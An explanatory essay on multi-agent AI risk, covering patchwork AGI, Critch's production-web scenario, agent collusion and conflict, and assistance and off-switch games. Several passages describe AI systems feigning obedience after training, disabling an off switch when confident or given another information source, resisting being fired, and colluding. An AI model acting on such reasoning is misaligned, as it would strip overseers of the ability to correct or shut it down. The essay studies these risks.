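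This explains how agents might divide up work, but it is a rather weak example of a new capability. The agents differ mostly in their tools, so a developer could give all the tools to one agent and have it write the report. A better example would be agents with access that nobody can combine. A bank's agent can see the bank's accounts and a hospital's agent can see patients' records, and making either agent more intelligent would not give it the other's access.

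Single agents are also improving quickly. One piece of evidence Tomašev and colleagues give for uneven skills is that most models couldn't reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The more one agent can do alone, the less likely a patchwork is to reach general capability first.

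### Why people would use many agents

The economic argument is that the most capable model costs too much for most tasks. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 invoices to sort. The best model costs 10 cents per invoice, or $1,000 in total, and a small one costs 1 cent, or $100. If the best model avoids 50 mistakes that would cost $10 each to fix, it saves the clinic $500 for an extra $900, so the clinic uses the small one. Tomašev and colleagues expect most tasks to be like this. Even if the best models become much cheaper, specialised ones may remain slightly cheaper. Progress would then depend more on finding better ways to route tasks among many models than on building one that can do everything. They call AGI, on this view, a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

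They add that groups of agents should coordinate better than groups of people. Agents can exchange information very quickly, and an orchestrator can deal with every member directly, without layers of management.

This is a good argument that many agents will exist, but a weaker one that general capability will appear first in a combination of them. Hospitals employ specialists even though all their employees have general intelligence, because a surgeon's time is too valuable to spend on invoices. Similarly, the first AGI could be a single system on one company's computers that few people could afford to use, while most of the company's customers kept using cheap specialists.

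### How a patchwork AGI might appear

The network could gain skills gradually as developers add agents. The pace would depend partly on how cheaply companies can substitute agents for human workers. New technologies such as electricity often lowered measured productivity while firms reorganised around them, then raised it. If agents remain expensive to connect, the network will stay sparse and general capability will arrive later. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if shared standards make connecting agents almost free, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

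General intelligence could also emerge suddenly. Somebody might introduce an orchestrator that is much better at dividing up tasks and finding the right agent for each, and the network's abilities would jump without anyone training a more capable specialist. An automated process might even introduce the orchestrator. Or the network might not need one, if agents can find each other and buy the skills they lack.

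Human participation complicates the definition of patchwork AGI. If a network can call on human experts for whatever its agents can't do, it can easily achieve general capability because the humans supply it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this arguably makes their claim trivial. They answer that the network still counts as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and give people only narrow or physical tasks.

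This fits badly with their own description of a mature agent economy, in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification". If people do the orchestrating, that economy is a very capable human organisation and fails the test. The test may also be hard to apply. A clinic manager who approves her orchestrator's plan has formally set the objective, even if she didn't read the plan.

Nobody may notice a patchwork AGI when it appears, since there is no single system to evaluate. Tomašev and colleagues propose a basic criterion, which is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough domains to count as general. They suggest monitoring:

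- the most complex tasks that the best groups of agents can complete
- how quickly new collaborations produce new kinds of ability
- whether stable clusters form that exchange a lot of information and act as lasting "intelligence cores".

If the change is continuous, there may be no threshold to detect, and monitors would have to follow the trends instead.

These signs would be difficult to measure in an open network. To show that no member could have solved a task alone, somebody would have to test each one with the same tools and computing budget, and no company can see all the agents that its own agents deal with. A stable cluster with heavy traffic may also be just an online shop and its payment provider. Monitoring should be easier inside the controlled markets that the same authors propose for agents.

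### The argument from past leaps in intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the vision of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". Their main reason is historical. They argue that each past leap in intelligence came from a new way of thinking together, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then put that knowledge into institutions that could plan over longer periods than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding, or needing to understand, what they did for the wider economy.

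Language models continue this sequence because they learn from the written record of that cooperation. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with an even larger number of agents. An agent with a hard problem would make copies of itself, give each copy a part of the problem, and combine the results. Any copy could do the same with its own part.

This is a reason to expect many systems even if each is highly capable. Individual humans have general intelligence, yet humans got most of their power from working together. Broad language models therefore weaken this argument less than they weaken the patchwork hypothesis.

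The history is less one-sided than Evans and colleagues suggest. The research that connects primate intelligence with group size also connects it with larger brains, so the individuals were improving too. More importantly, past leaps in intelligence may have been social because no human institution could double the size of its members' brains, which left cooperation as the main way to grow. AI developers can also build a larger model whenever they can pay for one.

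Evans and colleagues also treat the back-and-forth between perspectives inside a single model's reasoning as a "society of thought". This definition is so broad that it is hard to see what could count against the thesis, since even a future with one dominant model would be social.

They warn that policies against a single superintelligence may target "a technology that may never exist", because, they say, intelligence will grow "like a city". But a city can have a single ruler, and Bostrom's singleton can contain many independent agents.

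## The case that AI systems aligned one by one can still fail together

An intent-aligned AI system does its best for whoever instructs it. Some researchers think things could still go badly if every system were aligned in this way, because the systems would serve different people whose interests conflict. This worry applies whenever several capable systems have different owners, whether general capability appears in one system or in a patchwork of them.

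### From one system to many

The multiplicity thesis gives a reason to expect several owners soon after the first success. Critch and Krueger start from one person, or one united company, that has learned to delegate to one powerful AI system. They describe four ways in which this arrangement could end:

- Outsiders see how much the system can do and try to own or control part of it.
- The creators disagree about how to use it. They may never have discussed this if they doubted that the project would succeed.
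- The creators make money by selling copies.
- Other research groups see what is possible and build their own.

More people gain a say over the system when outsiders claim control or its creators quarrel, and sales and imitation increase the number of systems. The thesis is only that people will have incentives to do these things. A company with a decisive lead could refuse to sell copies and might stop its rivals from catching up. It would find it harder to prevent a quarrel among its founders or to refuse a government that wanted control.

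Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view on which nobody needs to prepare for such failures in advance, because people who can delegate safely to single AI systems will manage the rest through ordinary diplomacy and institutions. One precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to ban the production of CFCs, after scientists discovered in 1973 that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. Another is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has governed the internet's protocols without any formal hierarchy.

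On the pessimistic view, technology changes faster than people learn to coordinate its use. In the First World War, armies had machine guns and mustard gas but not the tactics to go with them. On 6 May 2010, interactions between competing firms' trading algorithms caused a sudden collapse in American share prices, known as the flash crash. Critch and Krueger also imagine half of all humans becoming able to think a thousand times faster within ten years. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

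Much of this disagreement is about speed. Fourteen years was quick for a treaty, but Ngo was unsure whether the ramp-up to AGI would take more than two years. The flash crash is rather weak support for the pessimists, since prices mostly recovered the same day. One reader of Ngo's *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021) thought the times when states nearly started a nuclear war would make a better example.

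Critch and Krueger recommend working out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation as a precaution, before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. They don't predict which view will turn out to be right. Their recommendation is hard to disagree with, but how much effort the work deserves compared with aligning single systems depends on how bad the failures would be.

### Ten faithful agents

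Suppose ten people each own an agent that does exactly what is best for its owner. Each agent can draw extra water from a shared well, which gives its owner a benefit of 3 but causes a loss of 0.5 to each of the ten owners, including its own. Drawing the water therefore leaves an agent's owner 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 better off, whatever the other nine agents do, so all ten draw it. Each owner then gains 3, loses 10 × 0.5 = 5, and ends at −2. If no agent had drawn extra water, each owner would have ended at 0.

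More generally, if *k* agents act, an owner whose agent acts gets 3 − 0.5*k* and an owner whose agent abstains gets −0.5*k*.

| Agents that act | Each owner whose agent acts | Each owner whose agent abstains | All ten owners together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −18 |
| 10 | −2 | – | −20 |

If one agent held back while the other nine acted, its owner would end at −4.5 and could fairly complain that it had served her badly.

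This result holds only if the action is worth more to an owner than her own share of the harm (3 against 0.5) but less than the total harm to everybody (3 against 5). With five owners, each action would cause 2.5 of harm in total, so everybody would gain 0.5 if all the agents acted. With seven owners, everybody would lose. The same agents with the same instructions can therefore be harmless in a small group and harmful in a large one, and a developer who tested five of them would see no problem.

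The outcome also depends on the agents deciding once, separately, and for their owners alone. If they met every day, each could punish the others for what they did the day before. If the owners cared about each other, faithful agents would take that into account. And if the agents were copies of one model, each might reason that the others would choose as it did, leaving a choice between −2 and 0. Some decision theorists recommend this reasoning to agents who face others very like themselves, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

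A contract changes the result without changing the agents. Suppose the owners agree that anyone whose agent acts will pay a penalty of 3. Acting now leaves an owner 0.5 worse off overall, so ten faithful agents abstain. The contract helps even if some owners don't sign. If seven sign and the other three agents act, each signatory ends at −1.5, which is still better than the −2 they would get without a contract. But each holdout ends at 1.5, so every owner would rather hold out than sign.

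A tax has the same effect if someone has the power to collect it. Each action harms the nine other owners by a total of 4.5, so a tax of 4.5 turns the acting owner's gain of 2.5 into a loss of 2. Unlike a ban, the tax leaves the action profitable for an owner who would earn 6 from it, which is more than the total harm of 5.

The ten owners do badly even though their agents are faithful, like the two clinics that bid against each other for gloves. Ten people acting for themselves would do the same, so this doesn't show that AI makes the problem worse. Hammond and colleagues suggest one way it could. Few people would bother to reserve a table at every restaurant in town and later cancel all but one, but an AI assistant could do this in minutes. They add that AI could help people find and monitor agreements, which would make contracts cheaper.

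### The production web

Losing 2 each is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. In January 2021, Ngo wrote that he had seen little compelling explanation of why interactions between many aligned AIs would be catastrophic. Later that year, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) presented several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or system causing it.

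A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that tends to play out no matter which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If somebody wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because anybody can walk in front. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away might find it easier to change the whole group's mind than hers alone.

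In his main story, technology companies sell AI tools that advise managers, and the managers find that the tools can do most of their work. Companies that let the tools decide move faster, so the others must follow or fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade more and more with each other, until they can make almost anything without outside help. They replace their remaining staff, who receive generous retirement packages, and stop using human-run banks because they are too slow.

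Regulators then have no paper trail to follow. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can persuade a court that the companies harm consumers. Board members worry, but they can't tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everybody is sure the companies don't, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need but machines don't.

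In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third, the banks automate and keep their customers. All the versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever produces faster. If one company's system were aligned or switched off, another company would take over its role. Critch therefore recommends reducing the pressure to compete, as well as giving each agent a strong preference against human extinction.

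One reader, who has everyone they mentor study the post, still objected that Critch assumes too much efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. This might only delay the process, but it would give people more time to respond.

### Whether an aligned firm would harm its shareholders

Christiano's more basic objection was that the story described ordinary misalignment, in many firms at once. An aligned firm would also automate, trade and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would do so for its shareholders, who need food and air. He asked at what point it would start using its resources against their interests. If disaster were approaching, he argued, an aligned AI chief executive would explain the situation to the board.

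He also doubted that competition would force firms to abandon people, because keeping humans safe and comfortable would cost a rich automated economy very little. Suppose that investors save 99% of their income on average, and one investor saves only 95% because she spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, her share of it would have fallen by about half. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is nearer a third, which helps his case.)

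Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his example, a company's board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, and rival boards have stopped holding theirs, so the board decides to stop too. The AI warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all of them to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may stand in the way. Small errors then compound. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero.

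Christiano replied that a system which keeps its board happy from day to day, while drifting away from what the board really wants, is a central example of misalignment. The dispute is partly about what "misalignment" means, since an AI that gives an honest warning, follows orders and then makes mistakes seems to fit Christiano's own definition of intent alignment. It matters more whether the AI would give back control when the board asked. An AI that refused would be misaligned by anybody's definition. If it agreed, the boards could still end the process if they acted together. A board that stopped alone would ruin its company without saving anyone, like the ten owners without a contract.

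Another commenter thought that governments would supply the contract. The commenter argued that governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction, that a handful of them could force a slowdown, and that governments would hear about the danger in time if their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie. Critch wasn't persuaded, and put the chance of two or more cultures racing each other to extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by one system at about 3% at most.

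They also disagreed about who would cooperate with whom. Critch expected the automated parts of rival economies to become good at bargaining over simple aims, such as producing more, while people remained bad at bargaining over complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Christiano asked why American widget makers would share their methods with Chinese ones, since firms that charged for their methods would do better. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But firms that served their shareholders would make that bargain too.

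Critch's best point is that a company's board may have good reason to supervise its AI less, and making the AI more loyal doesn't remove that reason. Christiano's best point is that this would lead to extinction only if the systems were misaligned or governments failed to intervene. The production web is therefore a plausible account of how people could lose control of companies, but it doesn't show that aligned systems would kill everyone.

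### How groups of agents fail

Extinction is also a high bar. Hammond and colleagues look at a wider range of failures, which they sort by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate:

- *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when a clinic's negotiating agent gets a discount on an order that its stock agent has cancelled.
- *Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. It includes wars, but also the losses of the ten owners.
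- *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as pricing algorithms at German petrol stations seem to have done.

They expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing selfish aims or hiding deals.

Seven risk factors make these failures more likely:

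- *Information asymmetries*: agents that know different things may deceive each other, or fail to reach a deal that would have suited them both.
- *Network effects*: a small change to one agent, or to the connections between agents, can change how the whole group behaves.
- *Selection pressures*: developers and users may favour agents with undesirable traits, for instance because aggressive agents win more often.
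- *Destabilising dynamics*: agents that keep adapting to each other can enter feedback loops, as the trading algorithms did in the flash crash.
- *Commitment and trust*: agents that can't make believable promises miss out on good deals, though the power to make binding commitments also makes threats more credible.
- *Emergent agency*: a group can develop abilities or goals that none of its members has.
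- *Multi-agent security*: groups give attackers new options, such as sending a swarm of agents or corrupting one agent that then corrupts others.

This is a useful list of what to look for, but it doesn't establish how likely any of these failures is. People also disagree about whose job it is to prevent them. A commenter on *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* argued that alignment only means making sure that a person's own AI isn't working against them, and that problems between AI systems belong to governance. Ngo answered that a person could trust one system without trusting a thousand copies of it working together. His answer seems right for copies with one operator, but it is less clear for the ten agents, since each is doing what its owner wants.

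### When systems expect different conventions

Agents can also fail because there are several good ways to cooperate and they choose different ones. Game theorists call this the problem of *equilibrium selection*. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and either is safe, but only if everyone chooses the same side. Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, who co-wrote the survey by Hammond and colleagues, has worked on this problem for advanced AI.

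Training agents separately is risky when they will need to cooperate. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a developer can find a strategy that guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Games that reward cooperation often have no such strategy, because the best move depends on the other player's habits. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The two sets of rules tell drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2. The researchers created the mismatch deliberately, so the experiment shows that incompatible conventions can cause failures, but not how often such conventions arise.

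If agents have the same goal and time to talk, the solution is easy. One announces what it will do and the others follow. It is harder when each convention favours somebody. Suppose that two clinics can share 100 boxes of gloves if their assistants agree on a division, and get nothing otherwise. Each box a clinic receives is worth 1 to it, but the smaller clinic has room for only 50. Economists have proposed several fair ways to divide such gains:

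- *The Nash solution* maximises the product of the two gains. With *x* boxes for the smaller clinic, the product is *x*(100 − *x*), which is greatest at *x* = 50, so each clinic gets 50.
- *The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The smaller clinic could have hoped for 50 and the larger for 100, so they get about 33 and 67.

If the smaller clinic's assistant insists on the Nash solution and the larger clinic's assistant insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they together demand about 117 boxes and get none. Neither assistant has been greedy or disloyal, and both clinics would have done better under either rule than with no deal.

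This complicates the hope that faithful agents will simply write contracts. The ten owners had conflicting interests, but they were all in the same position, so a fair contract would obviously treat them alike. Real owners are in different positions, and a developer that gives its agents a firm sense of fairness may make them less able to make deals with another developer's agents. It would help if developers agreed on a common rule, but each would have a reason to prefer the rule that suits its own customers.

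### What agents learn from other agents

Training agents together might teach them common conventions, but it could also teach them worse things. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo (2020) suggested that developers might create AGI by putting many agents into a rich simulated world where they compete and cooperate. Each agent's rivals improve as it does, so it keeps facing challenges of about the right difficulty without anyone designing them. Joel Leibo and colleagues call this an *autocurriculum*. AlphaGo learned Go similarly, by playing against itself, and competition and cooperation between humans were a large part of how human intelligence evolved.

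In 2021 Ngo listed four claims about such training: it is one of the most likely ways to build AGI, it is one of the most dangerous ways, standard safety techniques won't work on it, and it makes new techniques possible. Ngo did not endorse all four as stated.

The danger arises because what developers reward only loosely determines what agents learn. Suppose developers reward the agents for gathering virtual food. To get more of it, the agents might work out the physics of their world, invent a language and form coalitions. They might also learn to deceive and hoard. The developers want the general skills and don't care about the food, so changing the reward may do little to change the agents' goals. Most safety techniques depend on rewarding good behaviour, which is hard to define in a world built only for practice.

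Developers would then fine-tune an agent for a real job, such as running a company. An agent that had learned to hoard resources might lose the habit, or it might realise that it could get more resources later by acting obediently now. Ngo thought pretence was more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas losing the habit means removing a motive that training had reinforced for a very long time.

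Ngo proposed having humans give instructions inside the simulation and rewarding the agents heavily for obeying, especially when an instruction went against what they already wanted. One commenter pointed out that if developers told agents to jump and rewarded time off the ground, the agents would learn to jump off cliffs. Another expected agents to learn that obedience helps them survive, without coming to value it for itself. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but hoped that starting the instructions early, perhaps 20% of the way through training rather than 99%, would help.

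The claim about likelihood has held up least well, because today's leading models learned mostly from human text. But the argument about fine-tuning applies to any motive that a long earlier stage of training has made robust, whether or not that training took place in a simulated world. Ngo already thought GPT-3 was the existing system closest to what he described.

The claim about danger is also open to dispute. One reader of *Eight claims* observed that honesty, like deception, arose among humans who had to live with each other. Another replied that honesty arose because groups could penalize lying, and that an AI dealing with humans might face no such pressure.

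### Superintelligence trained alone

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, including Leibo, have the opposite worry, that developers train AI systems with too little interaction with others. They call the usual approach *solipsistic* because it treats everyone else as part of a fixed environment. Developers train a model on existing text, adjust it against a fixed measure of quality, and test it on benchmarks that don't react to it.

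The standard mathematical model of an agent, the Markov decision process, makes the same assumption. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the world moves to state *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). These probabilities don't depend on the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Once developers release the agent, other people and AI systems notice its policy π and adapt to it, so the probabilities become *P*<sub>π</sub>(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The agent may then do worse than it did in training. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the harder it exploits a pattern, the faster others will adapt and destroy the pattern.

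In one thought experiment, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Every system has done its job, but by the end of the evening fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people are without dinner.

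One objection is that a superintelligence could predict how others would adapt. Trivedi and colleagues answer that the superintelligence's release would create situations with no precedent in its data, that people change their behaviour when they know a system is predicting it, and that there are too many combinations of responses to model. They add that even perfect prediction wouldn't make it legitimate for an AI to impose decisions that nobody could contest. However, legitimacy would restrain only the AI, and people could still refuse to go along with it.

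These are good reasons to doubt that one system could plan for everybody's response, but weaker reasons to expect it to be uncooperative. Human text contains a great deal about bargaining and trust, and developers can retrain a model on what happened after its release, though the model would then be learning from the last round of responses. Trivedi and colleagues' conclusion is also partly true by definition, because they define cooperation as the process by which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which no system can do by itself, however its developers train it.

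A different objection is that competition will produce cooperative AI because users and regulators will reject systems that behave badly. Trivedi and colleagues accept that this can happen among parties who deal with each other repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish cheating. They argue that AI agents often don't meet these conditions, since their dealings may be anonymous and a company can retrain an agent or run it through a shell company. But whether agents meet these conditions depends on how companies deploy them. An agent with a lasting identity and a reputation to lose would have much the same reasons to cooperate as an ordinary business.

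## The case for modelling the human operator explicitly

Trivedi and colleagues object that developers treat everyone an AI system will meet as part of a fixed environment. Developers usually treat the operator this way too. Even with one clinic manager and one AI purchasing assistant, the result depends on both, because the manager chooses what to say and the assistant has to work out what she means. Some researchers therefore want to analyse the human and the AI together, with an explicit model of how the human behaves.

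### Why feedback needs an interpretation

Rohin Shah set out the general argument in 2019. An AI system can learn what a person wants only from what the person does, such as writing a *reward function* (a formula that scores outcomes), ranking two answers, demonstrating a task or pressing a stop button. These actions do not directly reveal what the person wants, so the system needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person's words, choices and corrections relate to what the person wants.

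In the popular story of the AI that turns the world into paperclips, somebody rewards the system for making paperclips, and the system takes the reward as a complete account of what it should do in every situation. A human employee would never interpret a reward that way. Shah treats a reward function as a piece of feedback like any other, and attributes the disaster to the system's bad model of the human.

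The person also needs to know how the system will interpret her behaviour. If it assumes her demonstrations are as good as anyone's could be, she ought to practise first. If it assumes she is teaching, she ought to go slowly and show it what to do when something goes wrong. Developers could train people to give the kind of feedback a system is designed to learn from. Shah pointed out that AI researchers have in effect had this training, since they have learned to write reward functions that produce the right behaviour. He thought supervisors might also have to be more cautious than usual while a system is learning, so that it learns to be cautious too.

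These claims are hard to dispute, but people disagree about whether developers should write down the model of the human or let the system learn one from data.

### Assistance games

The best-known way to model the human operator explicitly is the *assistance game*, a formal game in which a human and an AI share a goal that only the human knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method named in the title, infers what someone wants from what they do, assuming they act more or less optimally.

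"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes two faults in standard inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot infers people's goals from their behaviour. The first is that a robot that adopts the goals it infers would learn from watching people in the morning to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the goal of helping people achieve theirs. The second fault is harder to fix, because the method assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

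An assistance game consists of:

- a set of situations *s*, and the actions *a*<sup>H</sup> and *a*<sup>R</sup> that the human and the AI can take in them
- probabilities *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>) for what happens next
- a parameter *θ* that describes what the human wants, which the human knows and the AI doesn't
- a starting probability for each possible *θ* and starting situation, known to both
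- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; *θ*), which is the same for both players
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which determines how much later rewards count.

In each round both players see the situation, act, and see what the other did. The human's choices can depend on *θ*, but the AI's can depend only on what it has seen. A good solution is a pair of strategies that together earn as much reward as possible. Because both players want the same reward and the AI doesn't know what it is, the human has a reason to teach and the AI has a reason to learn without being told to.

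Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. Suppose a woman values each paperclip at 0.51 and each staple at 0.49. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she considers only the value of her own items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot learns that she prefers paperclips but not by how much. If it initially considered all values of *θ* equally likely, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of her own items by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

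An AI that assumed the human operator was acting for herself would misread her as soon as she tried to be helpful. The operator's behaviour depends on the AI's assumptions, which is the main reason to study the two together.

### Why uncertainty makes an AI defer

The most influential result about assistance games concerns shutdown. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. Critch and Krueger compare an incorrigible system to an employee who uses legal technicalities to make himself impossible to fire. Most goals give a system a reason to stay on, so even an AI that only has to fetch coffee would do better at its task if it kept people from reaching its off switch.

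Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when an AI would leave the switch alone. The AI is considering an action that is worth *U* to the human. *U* may be negative, and the AI doesn't know it. The AI has three options:

1. It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the AI considers possible.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
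3. It can propose the action and wait. A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and otherwise presses the switch, so the result is *U* or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

Since max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* and never smaller than 0, its average can't be smaller than either alternative:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative.

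Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The AI's only goal is the human's good, so it gains 4 by letting the human stop it.

The human's decision has to carry information. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the AI would do better to protect the switch.

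People fall somewhere between perfect judges and lightning. Suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever way the truth lies. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4, which is also the AI's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, and acting looks better than doing nothing, the AI defers exactly when the human is less likely to make a mistake than it is. For example, an AI that is 99% sure that acting is right won't defer to anyone who errs more than 1% of the time.

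Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and think it is sometimes right. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an AI that is confident enough would treat every adult the same way. People are better off by their own standards if that confidence is justified, but if it is mistaken, they have lost their chance to correct it. The AI can't tell from its own calculation which case it is in.

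Too much uncertainty can make the AI less useful. In a version of the game where the AI starts with a noisy estimate of the customer's preferences, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to pick an action worth proposing, and this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. They also warn that the result depends on the human being the AI's only source of information about *U*. If there were another source, the AI might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

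Later work adds conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a human who first communicates her preferences and an AI that uses a machine-learning model to estimate *U* from them. If she is fully rational, the AI never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the AI leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about *U*, so a model that produces a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty is dangerous. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that an AI playing an assistance game will shut down whenever a vigilant human would request it. One is that the human never requests a shutdown when continuing would be better. Another is that the AI knows what she has observed. For example, a clinic manager who has just heard that a supplier is bankrupt might stop a payment, and an assistant that didn't know she had heard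 this could mistake her decision for an error.

### The standard human model

All these results require a model of how people choose. Most researchers use *Boltzmann rationality*, in which a person is more likely to choose a better option but never certain to. If an option is worth *U* to her, she chooses it with probability proportional to exp(*βU*), where *β* measures how reliable she is. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. If two options differ in value by *d*, she chooses the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*βd*)).

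Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model of this kind for the fallible human at the off switch. The model is convenient for them because it makes serious mistakes very rare. At *β* = 1, a person deciding whether to allow an action worth +10 or −10 errs about once in 22,000 times. If the action is worth +0.1 or −0.1, she errs almost half the time. People take more care when more is at stake, but care doesn't help somebody who can't understand the proposal. A manager who can't follow a forty-page supply contract may approve a ruinous one as readily as a harmless one.

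The standard model treats every departure from the best choice as random noise, but people also make systematic mistakes. Suppose a woman has no preference between two brands of gloves but picks whichever comes first on the screen 88% of the time. An AI that uses the standard model and ignores position will infer the difference in value, *d*, that would produce this percentage. The model gives *βd* = ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2, so at *β* = 1 the AI concludes that she values the first brand 2 units more than the other. It would then give up something worth 1.5 units to her to get that brand instead of the other, leaving her 1.5 units worse off.

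This is *misspecification*, an error in a model's structure that more data of the same kind doesn't correct. A thousand more choices from the same screen would just make the AI more confident in its estimate of 2. Showing the brands in both orders would help. She would pick each brand 88% of the time when it came first and 12% when it came second, and an AI that allowed for the effect of position would infer that she had no preference. But somebody has to suspect that position matters before they can include it in the model, and people have many other habits that could affect their choices.

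*β* is also a guess. If the AI assumed *β* = 4, it would infer a difference of half a unit from the same choices. The data determine only the product of *β* and *d*, so an AI can't tell a careful person with a weak preference from a careless person with a strong one.

### Treating an instruction as evidence

The standard model can also describe the person who writes the reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She writes a reward function that works well on a test map with dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about, and may drive straight into it if it takes her reward function literally.

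They propose that the robot should treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. They assume she is likely to write a particular reward function if it produces behaviour she would like *in the place where she tested it*. In symbols, if *w* is what she really wants, the probability that she writes *r* is proportional to exp(*β* × the value, according to *w*, of what the robot does on the test map when it follows *r*). The robot can then use Bayes' rule to infer what she probably wants from what she wrote.

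The test map had no lava, so a robot that treats lava as harmless and one that treats it as terrible would have behaved identically there. Alice's reward function is equally good evidence for both views, and the robot should consider both. It then picks the plan with the best worst case. Suppose each step loses 1 point, the direct route takes 5 steps across lava, and the detour takes 9 steps. If lava is harmless, the direct route scores −5 and the detour −9. If crossing lava loses 100 points, the direct route scores −105 and the detour still scores −9. The detour has the better worst case, so the robot takes it.

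The clinic manager's instruction to keep costs down works the same way. She wrote it for ordinary months, when there are always enough gloves. Her willingness to pay double to avoid running out makes no difference in those months, so the instruction isn't evidence of whether she would. If gloves became scarce, an assistant that understood this would ask her whether to pay more.

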